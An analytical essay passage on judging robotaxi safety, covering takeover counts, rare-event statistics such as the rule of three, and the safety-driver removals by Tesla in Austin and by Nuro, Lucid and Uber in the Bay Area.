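Software can also lower the takeover count by changing when it hands control to the driver. *The Tesla Robotaxis Roaming Austin ‘Without Safety Monitors’ Are Accompanied by Cars* (Hurd, 2026) describes such a change to the driver-assistance software in Tesla's customer cars. The software used to hand over control immediately after certain errors, but now it keeps trying to recover by itself. On a drive from Los Angeles to New York in January 2026, this happened twice and worked both times, so the car arrived without a takeover. The change may well be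 an improvement, but judging it requires knowing what the car did while it was recovering, which the takeover count doesn't show.

### The arithmetic of rare events

Even a perfect record proves little about deaths until the distance is enormous. If an event happens at random at a rate of r per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is

e^(−r × n)

If events happen at a true rate of r per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one falls to 5% when r × n is about 3. A company that has driven n miles without an event can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n. To show fewer than one death per 100 million miles, it needs about 300 million miles without a death. In RAND's *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated 275 million miles because they used the actual American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

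The table applies the rule to Templeton's rough estimates for human drivers. The last column assumes 100 cars that average 25 mph (40 km/h) day and night.

| Event | Human drivers | Miles needed without an event | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash reported to the police | One per 500,000 miles | 1.5 million | 25 days |
| Injury crash | One per 2 million miles | 6 million | 100 days |
| Death | One per 80 million miles | 240 million | 11 years |
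| Pedestrian death | One per 600 million miles | 1.8 billion | 82 years |

A good ADS can easily fail this test. An ADS whose fatality rate is half the limit has only a 22% chance of covering the required distance without a death. If one death occurs, the required distance increases by more than half.

Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that 6.1 million miles were too few to draw conclusions about severe injuries. With no severe contact on the road or in the replays, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about one severe contact per 2 million miles. Waymo's 65,000 driverless miles in the same paper give a much looser limit of one per 22,000 miles.

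Minor collisions are more frequent than severe ones, so they provide evidence sooner. Schwall and colleagues suggest that they may also provide information about severe collisions if analysts account for the angle and type of each impact. This works only when the same weakness, such as following too closely, causes both, so it doesn't work for an ADS that rarely hits anything but occasionally fails to detect a pedestrian while driving at full speed.

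### Every update changes what was tested

The rule also assumes a constant rate, but developers keep changing the software. If the 100 cars in the table received a new version every month, each version would drive about 1.8 million miles. A month without a death would show only that the version's death rate is below one per 600,000 miles.

To add up the miles driven by several software versions, a company has to show that no update made the driving worse. This is hard for a learned policy because retraining it for one junction can change what it does at another. Waymo keeps a library of replayed takeovers and tests later software against them. These tests show whether an old failure has returned, but engineers have already fixed the software for those scenes, so passing the tests is weaker evidence of how it will handle new scenes. A company could withhold some takeovers from its engineers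 and use them only for the final test.

Crash rates from earlier versions are still relevant because most updates change only part of how the car drives. They become weaker evidence after a major retraining or a change to the sensors or vehicle.

### Tesla in Austin

Tesla started its Robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with safety monitors on board. On 22 January 2026, its chief executive, Elon Musk, announced that rides had begun "with no safety monitor in the car". Tesla called the rides fully unsupervised, SlashGear reported, and its share price rose by more than 4%.

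A passenger's video showed another car following the Robotaxi. Hurd concluded that Tesla had moved the monitors into the following cars. The passenger guessed that the second car was there for "validation", according to BGR's *Tesla's Robotaxis No Longer Have Safety Drivers In This US City*. About a week later, when SlashGear published its article, neither Musk nor Tesla had explained the car's purpose.

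A person in a following car is a poor substitute for a safety driver. At 30 mph (48 km/h) and two seconds behind, they would be 27 metres back, with the Robotaxi blocking much of their view. They could stop the Robotaxi only over a radio link, and whoever was driving would have to pay attention to both cars. They could help with problems that develop slowly, recover a stranded vehicle or record how it drove. The rides were still supervised if the person following had a stop button; otherwise, the following car provided almost no protection against a sudden error. Passengers couldn't protect against one either, since BGR reports that the software ignores anyone who pulls on the steering wheel.

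The change also took longer than the announcement implied. Signs that the entire Austin fleet was running without monitors on board emerged only in August, Bonk (2026) reported in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *数据显示，特斯拉Robotaxi在奥斯汀或已实现完全无监督运行* (2026), the evidence came from the creator of Robotaxi Tracker, an independent website that follows the cars. The absence of a monitor in the car doesn't show whether another car is still following it.

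Tesla said on 3 September that its fleet had driven more than a million unsupervised miles, up from 380,000 in late July (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). Even if nobody died during those miles, the statistical upper limit on the death rate would be one per 333,000 miles, about 240 times Templeton's estimate for human drivers. A million miles is enough to learn something about ordinary crashes if Tesla reports all of them and states which cars were truly unsupervised.

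The public had even less evidence in January, because Tesla withheld the descriptions of its Robotaxi crashes until May. The crash reports, passengers' videos and mileage totals do not show how often monitors had intervened before January, or what would have happened if they hadn't. Tesla may have had that evidence internally, but outsiders could not judge whether it justified removing the monitors.

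Remote staff can still advise the cars and drive them. Asianet Newsable's *Lucid, Uber Edge Closer To Taking On Tesla’s Robotaxi* (2026) reports that by late November, Tesla had also announced rides in Dallas in its new Cybercab. The earlier monitored rides in Austin used the Model Y, so evidence from them applies to the Cybercab only if Tesla can show that the two vehicles sense, brake and steer alike.

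### Nuro, Lucid and Uber in the Bay Area

Nuro develops the automated driving system (ADS) for a robotaxi that Lucid builds and Uber will offer in its app. Nuro (2026) says that supervised tests on public roads began in December 2025. *Uber, Nuro and Lucid Pull the Safety Driver From Their Bay Area* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the tests ran around the clock in the San Francisco Bay Area and Houston, always with a safety driver. From April 2026, selected Uber employees could order supervised rides in the Bay Area.

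Nuro got its California permit for driverless testing in May, according to Engadget's *Uber and Lucid start testing fully driverless rides for their robotaxis* (2026). InsideEVs' *Lucid Gravity Robotaxis Get California Permit That Tesla Hasn't Even Applied For* dates it to April. The difference matters because the state's new testing rules, which require applicants to describe their safety case, began to take effect on 28 April. The permit covers two counties and speeds of up to 45 mph (72 km/h), day or night, according to Electrek.

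The cars drove with no one on board on a closed course in Las Vegas before doing so on public roads. The scenarios included pedestrians crossing and other vehicles ignoring the right of way. Infobae's *Uber empezó a probar robotaxis sin nadie al volante en la Bahía* (2026) reports that Nuro also ran large-scale simulations. On 24 November, the three companies announced driverless tests in Palo Alto, Mountain View, Los Altos and Sunnyvale.

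This sequence is more cautious than Tesla's. The cars first drove without a person in places where they could not hurt the public, and employees will ride in them before paying passengers do. The companies also postponed the public launch from late 2026 to the first quarter of 2027. Nuro's chief operating officer, Andrew Chapin, said the company needed to refine the product and complete the final permits.

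The published account describes the kinds of tests but not their results. It doesn't give the number of closed-course runs, the share that the cars failed, or how many takeovers prevented a collision. The California DMV may have seen such figures, so the permit is some evidence that Nuro had a case for removing the safety driver, but outsiders can't check how strong that case was.

All the cars in Nuro's driverless phase have hardware and software upgrades over those in the previous phase, according to Kothari (2026) in *Lucid Gravity Robotaxis Just Took A Major Step Toward Commercial Launch*. Better sensors or computers would probably help, but the supervised miles from the earlier cars don't establish that. Nuro could strengthen its case by publishing how far the upgraded cars drove with safety drivers before going driverless.

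People still support the cars from outside. Nuro told Senator Markey that its remote staff can advise a vehicle but cannot drive it. Passengers will be able to contact support or ask the car to pull over, according to GeekRadar's *Uber’s Lucid robotaxi starts testing with the driver’s seat empty* (2026). In Houston, safety drivers are still behind the wheel.

### When should the driver leave?

One argument for early removal is that a passive safety driver adds little safety once the ADS rarely fails. Suppose it fails dangerously once per million miles and a bored driver misses half of the failures. A full-time driver who covers 50,000 miles a year would then prevent one crash every 40 years on average. If drivers caused crashes as often as they prevented them, for instance by braking for no reason, they would provide no net safety benefit.

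In Waymo's 2019 data, safety drivers prevented an estimated 27 of 46 contacts, or about one per driver every four and a half years at 50,000 miles a year. Most of the prevented contacts would have been minor. But Waymo was already running some driverless cars in the same area, so the data are good evidence against assuming that a fairly mature system no longer benefits from safety drivers.

The other argument is that some behaviour appears only when nobody is in the driver's seat. A safety driver can move a stranded car, talk to a police officer or tell a passenger why the car has stopped. As GeekRadar notes, a driverless car has to stop predictably and explain the pause to someone in the back seat. A company won't find out how well its car handles these situations if an employee always steps in first.

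But much of this testing doesn't require removing the safety driver. A company can tell its safety drivers to brake or steer whenever there is danger, but not to step in when the car has stopped safely and can be helped remotely. It can also rehearse breakdowns and police stops on a closed course. Unscripted encounters with the public will still produce surprises, so a period of driverless testing is eventually necessary. This is a reason to remove a few drivers, but only a weak one until the other evidence is in.

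The strongest argument against removing the safety driver early is that pedestrians and other drivers bear much of the risk without having agreed to it, while the company gets an earlier launch and sometimes a higher share price. But the company can't wait for proof about deaths, because driving the hundreds of millions of supervised miles required would take years, and it would still need replays to separate the ADS's performance from its safety drivers' interventions. It therefore has to decide with incomplete evidence and limit the harm if it is wrong.

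Starting with few driverless miles is an effective way to limit the risk. If an ADS killed someone once every 10 million miles, eight times as often as human drivers on Templeton's estimate, it would have a 1% chance of doing so in its first 100,000 miles and a 63% chance in its first 10 million. In the 2020 paper, Waymo reported about 1% as many driverless miles as supervised ones. Low speeds and familiar routes reduce the risk further, although results from quiet streets don't justify moving to busier ones.

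Before removing any safety driver, a company should at least replay its takeovers, search the rest of its recordings for errors the drivers missed, and test the exact software and vehicle it plans to use. It should also decide in advance which events will put safety drivers back in the cars, since that decision becomes harder once the company has announced a launch.
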